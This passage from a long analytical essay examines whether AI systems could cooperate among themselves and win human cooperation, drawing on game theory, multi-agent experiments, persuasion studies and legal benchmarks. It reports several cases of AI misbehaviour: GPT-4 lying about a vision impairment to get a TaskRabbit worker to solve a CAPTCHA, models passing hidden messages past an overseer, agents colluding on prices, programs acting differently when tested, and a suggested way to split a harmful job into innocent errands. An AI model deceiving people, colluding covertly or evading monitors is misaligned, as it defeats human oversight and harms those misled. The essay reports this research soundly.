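With the numbers in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. When *δ* is 0.5, cooperating and cheating both earn 6 points. When it is 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and cheating earns 14. Economists call *δ* the discount factor. It can also include impatience, since a player who cares little about future points behaves like one who may not play again.

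The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the victim notices at once. If discovering the cheating takes *m* rounds, the cheat collects *T* each round until then, and the condition becomes *δ*^*m* ≥ 0.5. For a delay of ten rounds, *δ* has to be at least 0.93. Software should be able to keep *m* small, because it can keep a complete log of what a partner has delivered and check every entry. Two agents that trade all day also have little reason to discount the next round, which may be a second away.

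However, an owner may start an agent for a single purchase and delete it afterwards. That agent has no next round, so the threat of retaliation works only if it is aimed at someone who will still be around, such as the owner. The threat also fails against a cheat that can return under a new name, which is easier for software than for a fishing crew. Even when *δ* is close to 1, the condition shows only that cooperation can last once both players expect it. If both expect defection, they will keep defecting.

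Most people in a large economy are strangers to each other, so they rely on reputation. In the standard model, a helper gives up *c* to provide somebody else with a benefit *b*, and helps only those with a good record. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the textbook result that this strategy can resist free riders if *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the probability of knowing the other's record. If *b* is twice *c*, *q* has to be above one half. Among humans, *q* tends to fall as the population grows. AI agents that all consult one reliable database could keep it near 1 in a population of millions, which is probably the best theoretical reason to expect them to cooperate on a larger scale than people. But humans can use databases too, as lenders do when they check a credit record, and somebody has to keep the records accurate.

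### Programs that read each other

Software can sometimes cooperate even when the game is played only once. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) credits Howard and McAfee with earlier examples from the 1980s.

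The simplest successful program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two players who both submit it get 3 points each. If one of them switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is what Tennenholtz called a *program equilibrium*. People have no close equivalent, because they can't read each other's intentions directly before deciding whether to trust each other.

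The arrangement is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single comment to the code is enough to end cooperation, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two companies that had independently written equivalent programs would therefore get 1 point each.

A more robust kind of program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and defects if it can't find one. It can cooperate with a partner whose code is different, and it never cooperates with a defector. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that two of these programs will cooperate with each other if they have enough room to search for proofs, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem,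 a result in logic from 1955. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. Here, a proof that both programs cooperate would make them both cooperate, so such a proof exists.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in this game, because a program facing one that always defects can do no better than to always defect too. Duclaux and colleagues therefore simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the kinds that scored best became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation.

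Their most important result for AI agents applies when a program has only partial information about its opponent. If each player can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the benefit of reading code disappears and only the equilibria of the original game remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing a program from outside has this weakness, since the program can behave well on the test questions and differently on everything else.

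Today, a commercial AI agent that negotiates with another company's agent normally sees its messages but not its inner workings. Even with access to the billions of numbers that make up most of a language model, nobody can reliably predict how it will act. A partner that offers its code for inspection may also be running something else, a worry that Bayesian Investor raises about cooperation based on reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which players can read each other's code, and saw both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerge.

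Exact copies may have another way to reach cooperation. An agent that knows it faces a copy of itself could reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so the realistic outcomes are 3 points each if both cooperate or 1 point each if both defect. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, since one copy's choice does not cause the other's. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), philosophers have mostly considered exact copies and have discussed only informally whether the argument extends to agents that are merely similar. Two rival firms' agents would usually be similar rather than identical, perhaps the same model with different instructions.

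### What AI agents do in experiments

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early test of whether language-model agents can develop cooperation by themselves. Twelve agents each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the agents met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double the amount. No two agents met twice, so an agent could not repay a partner directly. But a donor could see how much its partner had given in the previous round, and some of what earlier partners had given before that. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents joined them and received the survivors' strategies as advice. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this process for ten generations, with five separate runs for each of three models.

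The models behaved very differently. In each model's best run, the average share that agents gave away rose by 4.35 percent per generation for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose by 1.23 percent for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell by 1.65 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Small differences at the start also seemed to matter. In the two Claude runs where cooperation failed to develop, first-generation agents gave 44 and 47 percent on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three successful runs.

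Vallinder and Hughes then let agents pay to punish a partner by destroying twice what they spent. Claude agents ended up richer, although they punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14 percent of encounters and ended up much poorer. These are 2024 models, so the scores are out of date. It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) repeats Vallinder and Hughes's own doubt that Claude may make a strategy a little more generous each time it rewrites one, whichever agents survive.

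Newer and more intelligent models don't necessarily cooperate more readily. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the agents played a single round with no further arrangements, all the models defected throughout, which is the rational choice in such a game. The paper also cites earlier findings that models with stronger reasoning tend to be less cooperative.

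They then added one of four arrangements: repeated play with the same partner, changing partners whose past behaviour was visible, a mediator, or a contract. The mediator is an outside party that players can let decide for them, and it announces in advance how it will act depending on which players delegate to it. The contract makes players pay each other for certain choices. Suppose both players in the game above agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, more than the 1 for defecting too. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

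Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediators worked best at getting AI agents to cooperate. Cooperation based on repeated play deteriorated badly when the partners varied, which suggests that reputation alone may not sustain cooperation among millions of agents. In simulated populations where successful agents spread, cooperation became more common under these arrangements, so competition did not undermine it. The agents needed much the same help to cooperate as people do. Contract payments happen automatically in a game, but outside it someone has to enforce them, as Pistor argues for contracts between humans.

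Larger groups did worse in a study by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, write strategies for three games, and turned the strategies into programs so that groups of up to 256 could play. In one game, every player has a point to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each gets 2 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. But a contributed point returns only half a point to the player who gave it in a group of four, and about 0.03 points in a group of 64.

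Willis and colleagues instructed half of the strategies to serve the group and half to serve themselves. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and instruction had earned more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and everyone earned little. Hammond and colleagues report a similar result from an older test in which 15 models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the best models avoided ruining the resource in only 54 percent of runs.

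But Willis and colleagues deliberately made their agents anonymous and gave them no way to communicate. Each agent could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. This removes most of the advantages described above, so the study is better evidence about how group size affects cooperation without institutions than about the limits of AI cooperation.

Few of these experiments include people, so it is hard to say whether AI systems cooperate better than humans. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares nine models with data from a human experiment in which players in a network faced a dilemma with their neighbours. One version of Meta's Llama 4 came close to the human average. The models' behaviour also varied less than people's, so groups can reach similar levels of cooperation in different ways. On this evidence, AI agents are not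 reliably more cooperative than humans in the same position.

### Conventions and large teams

Some cooperation involves no temptation to cheat. Drivers all want to avoid a crash, and it hardly matters whether they keep left or right as long as they all do the same. Such a convention is a simple shared institution. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that populations of language models develop shared conventions spontaneously. This gives some support to Harari's idea of inter-computer realities, although a convention is much simpler than a currency. The same paper mentions experiments in which agents followed a majority less strongly as the group grew, so conventions may spread less easily in very large populations.

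Separate groups of AI systems can also adopt conflicting rules. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. The models were already old at the time, but each had learned its own rule correctly, so the failures did not come from a lack of skill. Agents could avoid such failures by agreeing on a rule beforehand, if they have time to communicate.

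A common objection is that agents in large teams hinder each other. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) tested thirteen models on five tasks in which each agent saw only the five-by-five square of cells around it and had to coordinate through local messages. Results varied widely, and the models had difficulty coordinating without a leader.

Events have since weakened this objection. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had shared a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. These agents came from one developer and largely shared an aim, so the case shows that big teams of agents can coordinate but provides little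 evidence about agents whose owners compete.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Rivalry between owners may prevent their AI agents from cooperating. Two neighbouring petrol stations can use identical software, but each wants the other's customers, so the two copies will work against each other, as two lawyers from the same law school do when they represent opposing sides. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that even if every agent faithfully serves its owner, conflict remains wherever the owners' interests diverge.

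Agents that set prices for rivals can nevertheless end up cooperating. The two stations are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which charging a high price counts as cooperating and undercutting the neighbour counts as defecting. If each station knows that a price cut will bring retaliation tomorrow, both may keep prices high without talking. Competition authorities find this hard to deal with because they usually look for an agreement, and there may be none.

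Algorithms can learn to collude without being instructed to. Calvano and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 2020. According to Hammond and colleagues' summary, learning algorithms that acted independently in a simple simulated market discovered collusion. In a real market, many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised the margin over wholesale prices by 28 percent in places with two competing stations, and by 9 percent across all markets with some competition. They inferred collusion from the pattern of margins, and the inference is reasonable because the rise was much larger where only two stations had to coordinate.

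High prices alone don't prove collusion. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. This was a malfunction, and neither seller profited from it.

Researchers had studied language models less than the older pricing programs by early 2025, when Hammond and colleagues listed only a handful of studies, including one by Fish and colleagues from 2024. Language models could in principle agree in secret, which the older programs could not. In experiments by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 passed a hidden message inside innocent-looking text, undetected by an equally capable overseer, 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3.5. The rate rose when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, and copies of the same model would share a great deal of knowledge.

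So divided ownership is a weaker barrier to cooperation between AI systems than it looks, at least when the cooperation benefits the owners. The petrol stations' software cooperated because collusion made money for each owner. AI systems would need a different motive to cooperate against their owners.

Cold Takes considers the hope that many companies and governments, each with its own AI systems, would keep one another in check. It argues that this balance offers no protection if AI systems as a whole have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, because their total number and resources would then be what matters. The conclusion follows from that condition, but the condition is the main thing the hopeful side disputes. Bayesian Investor expects AI systems to cooperate more with each other than with people, but does not know how far that will go. The post also describes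 the engineer Eric Drexler's suggestions for making collusion harder, such as having different kinds of systems criticise each other's answers and giving each system only the information its task requires. These precautions cost money, and a typical software company may not bother with them.

### When a thousand copies count as one

Agents that all run the same model are easier to coordinate, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if a thousand drivers can take either of two roads and their navigation agents all run one model, the agents could read the same traffic report, conclude that the northern road is clear, and block it by sending every driver there.

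Economists study the *minority game*, in which every player picks one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment that mixes agents running an advanced model with agents running a smaller one. It sets out two theoretical extremes. In one, the advanced agents herd, all reacting to the same signal and ignoring that the others are doing so too. In the other, they spread themselves across the two sides as well as the game allows. The two predictions are the same while advanced agents are a small share of the population, but differ once that share passes a threshold. Herding may therefore go undetected until a model becomes popular.

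A formula from statistics gives an idea of how much independence is lost. If *n* agents make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their combined judgement is about as reliable as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

fully independent agents. For a thousand agents and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is about ten. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it is one, and asking the other 999 copies adds nothing.

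This creates a problem for premise 2, which counts cooperating members through the number *n*(*x*). A thousand copies count as a thousand members for reading a thousand contracts by this evening, but they may count as ten for deciding whether a contract is a good idea. For loyalty, they may count as a single member, because identical copies with identical instructions are likely to obey or refuse together, while the soldiers and police in Arendt's account of revolutions can each decide separately to stop obeying.

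A large group of copies of one AI system is much easier to keep united than a human organisation of the same size. When Philip IV of France planned to arrest the Templars, any of his officials could have warned them. An owner who uses copies to carry out a plan has less reason to worry about betrayal, unless the copies share a fault. An enemy who found that fault could turn every copy against the owner with a single misleading message.

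## Whether people would cooperate with AI systems

Political power over people needs human voters, staff and officials. Copies of an AI system may stay more united than any army, but they cannot vote, and without robots they cannot guard a building. Premise 2 therefore depends partly on whether humans would cooperate with them. An AI system could persuade people, pay them, or hold a position that they obey. Researchers have measured persuasion far more carefully than payment or authority, but those two may matter more because neither requires people to change their minds.

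### What a short conversation can do

The largest experiments on AI persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models that argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved participants an estimated 15.9 points, and moved those who had disagreed at the start an estimated 26.5 points.

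Model size and personal information about the participant affected persuasion less than many people had feared. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Using personal information about the participant added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

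The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. These results don't fit well with Harari's emphasis on stories, although conversations about topics such as rail fares are a poor test of what holds a religion together.

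The models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate overall, but when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information to persuade, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

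Experiments published in *Nature* tested whether chatbots could sway voters before real elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot two months before the 2024 presidential election. On a 100-point scale, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

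None of this showed that AI was better at persuasion than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

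| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly but still lost by 4.1 points. The debaters had taken a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Humans cannot overcome this speed advantage through training, at least in writing. The result might be different face to face or between friends.

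Gaining a follower takes more than changing someone's opinion, because a follower has to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and strategies that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised. An AI system may therefore help a movement mainly by getting people to act on views they already hold.

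### From a survey to an election

The persuasive effects fade with time. In the *Science* experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the shift remained after a month. The researchers who had tested the debaters contacted their participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

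A harder problem for a would-be persuader is getting people to talk at all. The experiments paid their participants, and voters have other things to do. For a rough estimate, suppose a campaign messages *M* voters, a share *r* have a conversation, a share *s* of those switch sides, and a share *k* of the switchers stay switched until polling day. The campaign gains

*M* × *r* × *s* × *k* voters.

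KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, hired the company Convos to message more than a million voters (*M*). Just over 10,000 conversations followed, so *r* was about 1 percent. For *s*, The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that roughly one in 25 participants in the United States changed their voting intention, and one in ten in Canada and Poland. About a third of the American effect lasted a month, so this estimate uses one third for *k*. The result is around 130 votes at the American rate and 330 at the Canadian one.

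Taylor won by a large margin and didn't need them. But George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, and with it the presidency. The value of *r* could also rise. A consultant quoted in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* says that 5 to 10 percent of people respond to such texts. The effects found in the surveys are much smaller in elections, but they could still decide a close one.

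So far, people mostly haven't discounted messages they know come from a machine. Participants in both 2025 studies knew they were talking to an AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The Wisconsin chatbot called itself a virtual assistant in a message seen by Wisconsin Public Radio. Distrust may show up earlier, among the 99 percent who never started a conversation, which a paid survey cannot measure.

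Rival campaigns can buy the same models, and if each side's chatbot moves as many voters as the other's, the net effect is close to zero. This is a good reason to doubt that whoever uses AI will win every election. It does less to protect human influence, because both campaigns now depend on a few suppliers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these suppliers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The effects also wouldn't cancel out on any question where the rival systems favored the same answer, such as whether the law should treat AI systems as persons.

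In all these experiments, a human chose the cause that the AI promoted. Someone who signs a petition for nuclear disarmament after talking to a chatbot has joined a disarmament campaign and has no obligation to the chatbot. Unless the AI is pursuing an aim of its own, its persuasion increases the number of people cooperating with whoever instructed it.

### Attachment

Harari expects people to become loyal to the machine itself. In *Nexus* he describes Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot was conscious and lost his job after saying so publicly. He also describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. A chatbot that Chail regarded as his girlfriend had encouraged him. Harari concludes that intimacy is a powerful political weapon because people listen to those they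 love.

Two striking cases cannot show how common this is. Warmth also does not explain the results with strangers. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by 7. Human persuaders who relied on stories, values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But the conversations with the AI lasted only fourteen minutes, which is too short for people to become attached to a chatbot.

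Longer studies do find attachment, mostly among heavy users. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in a randomised trial published in 2025. Those who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, and socialised less with other people. It is unclear whether heavy use caused these differences or lonely people used the chatbot more. The trial measured emotional dependence but not whether users would obey the chatbot.

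Attachment may matter most by raising *r*, which campaigns struggle to do. A companion app does not have to send a million texts and hope for replies, because its users come back every day. Some apps also pressure users to stay. A Harvard Business School team led by Julian De Freitas examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps and found that more than a third of the replies used guilt, curiosity or similar pressure to delay the user's exit. In the team's experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than affection. If repeated conversations also renew a persuasive effect that would otherwise fade, a companion could influence its users far more than any campaign chatbot does, but the persuasion experiments above mostly tested single conversations.

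### Paying people

AI systems can get people to cooperate by paying them, without having to persuade them. Software has been able to hire people since 2005, when Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where a program can post small online jobs and pay whoever completes them. An AI agent can hire someone for a physical task, such as photographing a shop window, in much the same way. The agent describes the task and offers a price. When a worker accepts, the marketplace holds the money, and the agent releases it after checking the photograph the worker uploads as proof. The worker does not need to trust the agent or know that it is an AI.

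In safety tests before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model got a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether the model was a robot, and solved the puzzle after it claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher had carried out the model's actions on the site, so the model had not hired the worker on its own. In February 2026 a site called RentAHuman opened for AI agents to hire people. Agents can search its listings by skill, place and hourly rate. A reporter for *Wired* who tried it soon afterwards found mainly publicity errands for AI start-ups. The AI agent that runs Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, has hired human staff for longer-term jobs.

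These cases are small, but they show that software can act in the physical world without robots, which removes one objection to Harari's argument. They also suggest that an agent could get help from people who would refuse to do harm knowingly, by dividing a harmful job into errands so ordinary that none of the workers would recognize its purpose.

Cost limits how many people an AI system could hire. At £15 an hour and 1,800 hours a year, one full-time worker costs £27,000 a year, and 10,000 cost £270 million. An AI system would need a steady income to keep a staff that large, as the East India Company did when it used Bengal's taxes to pay its soldiers. Paid workers also leave when the money stops, and some refuse orders that could put them in prison. Weber doubted that pay alone could hold a staff together, and his doubt applies even more strongly to people who have never met their employer.

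### Albania's AI minister

An AI system would spend less to get people's cooperation by holding an office than by paying them. Harari expects AI to gain power as a bureaucrat inside institutions that people already obey. He gives the example of a top American tax lawyer, who is weaker than any lion in the savannah but can direct the power of courts and government departments from inside the legal system.

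Albania seemed to test this in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister in his new government. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the state's website for public services. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that Albania's National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama said Diella would gradually take over decisions about which companies win government contracts and make the bidding completely free of corruption.

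Diella's legal position was much more modest. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he held the powers of the office and could switch the system off. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, and the government did not explain what human oversight the tender decisions would have. In Searle's terms, Diella had the title of minister but not the recognised rights and duties that make someone a minister.

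Humans also controlled the software, and their conduct soon drew scrutiny. On Diella's first anniversary, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed it was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, which Diella was supposed to prevent. The allegations concern the agency's officials, and nobody has suggested that the AI system rigged anything. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Rama has not dropped the project. On 25 September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

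Diella is therefore weak evidence that people will obey an AI official, but fairly good evidence that politicians can use one to look impartial. Citizens who believe that a machine chose the winning bid may look less closely at who configured the machine. A later prime minister could also abolish the post, which supports the objection that whoever grants an office can take it away.

Authority that an AI system holds in practice, without being formally granted it, may be harder to withdraw. Harari describes a dispute over Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. Some of his sources told him that people bombed what the system recommended with very little checking, while others said that human analysts reviewed each target thoroughly. He was not sure whom to believe, and thought practice had probably varied during the war. In both accounts, the officer has the legal authority. But if the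 officer never rejects a recommendation, the system in effect decides, and there is no decree to revoke. To take the decision back, the army would need enough people with the time and skill to make it themselves.

### Hadfield's worry about norms

AI systems might also gain power if people cooperated less with one another. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, raises this possibility in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024). She says she worries about AI that disrupts the "intricate evolved systems of cooperation" by which humans live, rather than about an AI that wants to crush humanity.

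Hadfield's argument starts from a view of human success close to Harari's. People did well because they specialised and traded, which they could do because norms, rules and institutions gave them confidence that others would do their part. If you collect water while I collect berries, each of us relies on the other to come back and share. In a modern economy, the people you rely on are mostly strangers, but an employee has to show identification and a company has to register a name, an address and someone whom others can sue. Hadfield wrote in 2024 that an AI agent could start doing business with none of these.

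Suppose an AI agent takes your deposit and disappears. You may not be able to find out who launched it, and tracing them may cost more than you lost. If you do find them, they can say they told it only to make money and could not have foreseen the fraud. Courts usually hold people responsible for what they should have known to avoid, so Hadfield expects courts to struggle with behaviour that nobody could have predicted. When a rule becomes expensive to enforce, people enforce it less, and cheating becomes more profitable.

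The reputation model from the experiments with AI agents shows how the damage could spread to dealings between humans. If help is worth twice as much to the recipient as what the helper gives up, helping strangers benefits the helper only when *q*, the chance of knowing a stranger's record, exceeds 0.5. Suppose people know the record of 80 percent of those they deal with. If untraceable agents then come to make up half of all partners and people cannot tell them from humans, *q* falls to 0.4. Helping strangers no longer benefits the helper, even though the humans are as honest as before.

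Markets have long had ways to limit fraud by strangers. For example, a platform can hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive, whoever the seller is. Hadfield proposes that the law require AI agents to register and that anyone dealing with one check its registration. Either a named person or company would be responsible for each agent, or the agent itself would be liable and hold assets to pay damages.

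These measures would protect the trust that human cooperation needs, but they would also make AI agents much better partners. Most people would hesitate to work for an anonymous program, but they would have less reason to refuse one that is registered, has money in the bank and can be sued.

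## Whether legal skill can be computed, and what it would win

An AI agent that owns property and can be sued would need to know what the law lets it do. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that AI will surpass humans in law. A lawyer has to know the rules, apply them to the facts of a case, find gaps in them, draft documents, argue in court and sometimes get the rules changed. At the end of 2026, AI systems are good at the first few of these skills. Success in arguing cases and changing rules depends much more on whether other people agree.

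### Knowing the rules and applying them

Language models have memorized less law than Harari's phrase "bureaucratic natives" suggests. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 questions about American law, which practising attorneys had written around new sets of facts. An answer counted only if it contained everything the attorneys thought necessary and its cited sources checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully answered 42.9 percent of the questions when it could search the web and a database of court opinions, but only 8.7 percent without those tools.

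Newer models do better. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with about 56 percent, on its leaderboard of 5 November 2026. Models have the most trouble when authorities conflict, for instance when two courts have read the same statute differently. All models averaged 20.7 percent on such questions, compared with 28.4 percent overall.

The leaderboard gives no score for human lawyers, so we can't tell whether 56 percent is better or worse than a good associate would score. The same company did include lawyers in a 2025 study. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), three legal AI products and ChatGPT all beat lawyers who researched by hand, and finished within four points of each other. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that key vendors stayed away,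 and that at least one took part but did not want its results published. These omissions might make legal products as a group look better than they are, but they don't explain why ChatGPT, a general-purpose system, also beat the lawyers.

Tax returns are a good test of applying rules to facts, because each one has a right answer. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, found that GPT-6 calculated only 66 percent of American returns correctly when it worked them out directly, even with web search. They then had the model turn the official forms and instructions into a program, one function for each box on the form. They ran the program on worked examples and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong number. The finished program got all 51 returns in a separate test right. In a check of 50 functions written by another model, Claude Opus 5.5, they even found a mistake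 in the human-written reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000. (Six of the other functions contained mistakes by Claude.)

In both tests, somebody had already prepared the facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) objects that legal benchmarks in general measure reasoning about clear questions, after a person has done the lawyer's work of finding out what matters. Clients rarely arrive with clear questions. On Chinese legal tasks, *LexRubric* (2026) found that most strong models did better on judicial exam questions than on consultations, where they had to work out what the user wanted and organise the facts. This objection is strong for a tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction, but weaker for an AI-run company, which could keep a complete and orderly record of everything it had done.

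### Drafting documents and going to court

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tests whether agents can produce finished legal work. One sample task is to read a takeover target's contracts and report which ones a change of owner would affect. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, from May 2026, the best model passed 7.1 percent of tasks. OpenAI has since released a version of its strongest model for law firms (*Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). Version 6.2 of that system leads Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* with 20.8 percent. Gemini 4 Argon leads a separate run, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), with 27 percent. The three tests differ in their details, so the rise from 7 percent is only a rough measure of progress.

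Astra for Law met 94.4 percent of the individual requirements, which is compatible with these low pass rates because a report passes only if it meets every requirement. If a report had 27 requirements and the system had an independent 94.4 percent chance of meeting each one, it would have about a 21 percent chance (0.944²⁷) of meeting them all. How much these gaps matter depends on who handles the document next. A senior lawyer can add a missing clause to a contract in minutes, but an AI-run company that signed its own drafts would have nobody to do that. Harari's argument concerns AI acting without such help, so the pass rates are more relevant to it than the 94.4 percent figure.

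The best-known failure of AI in court is the invented citation. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of similar cases from around the world. The best systems now rarely do this. Artificial Analysis counts fabrications that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, and found 0.03 per task for Astra for Law. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met slightly more of the task requirements than Astra but had 1.68 fabrications per task, so a document can be thorough and still be unsafe to file.

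Judging is harder to assess. *Magis-Bench* (2026) tested 23 models on 74 questions from Brazilian exams for would-be judges, and none reached 70 percent of the maximum score. In March 2025, a New York appeals court stopped a video argument within seconds, when the judges learned that the man on the screen was an AI-generated avatar. They objected to the speaker, not to the quality of the argument, and whether the law could ever let an AI appear in its own name is a separate question from skill.

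### A tax code as a program

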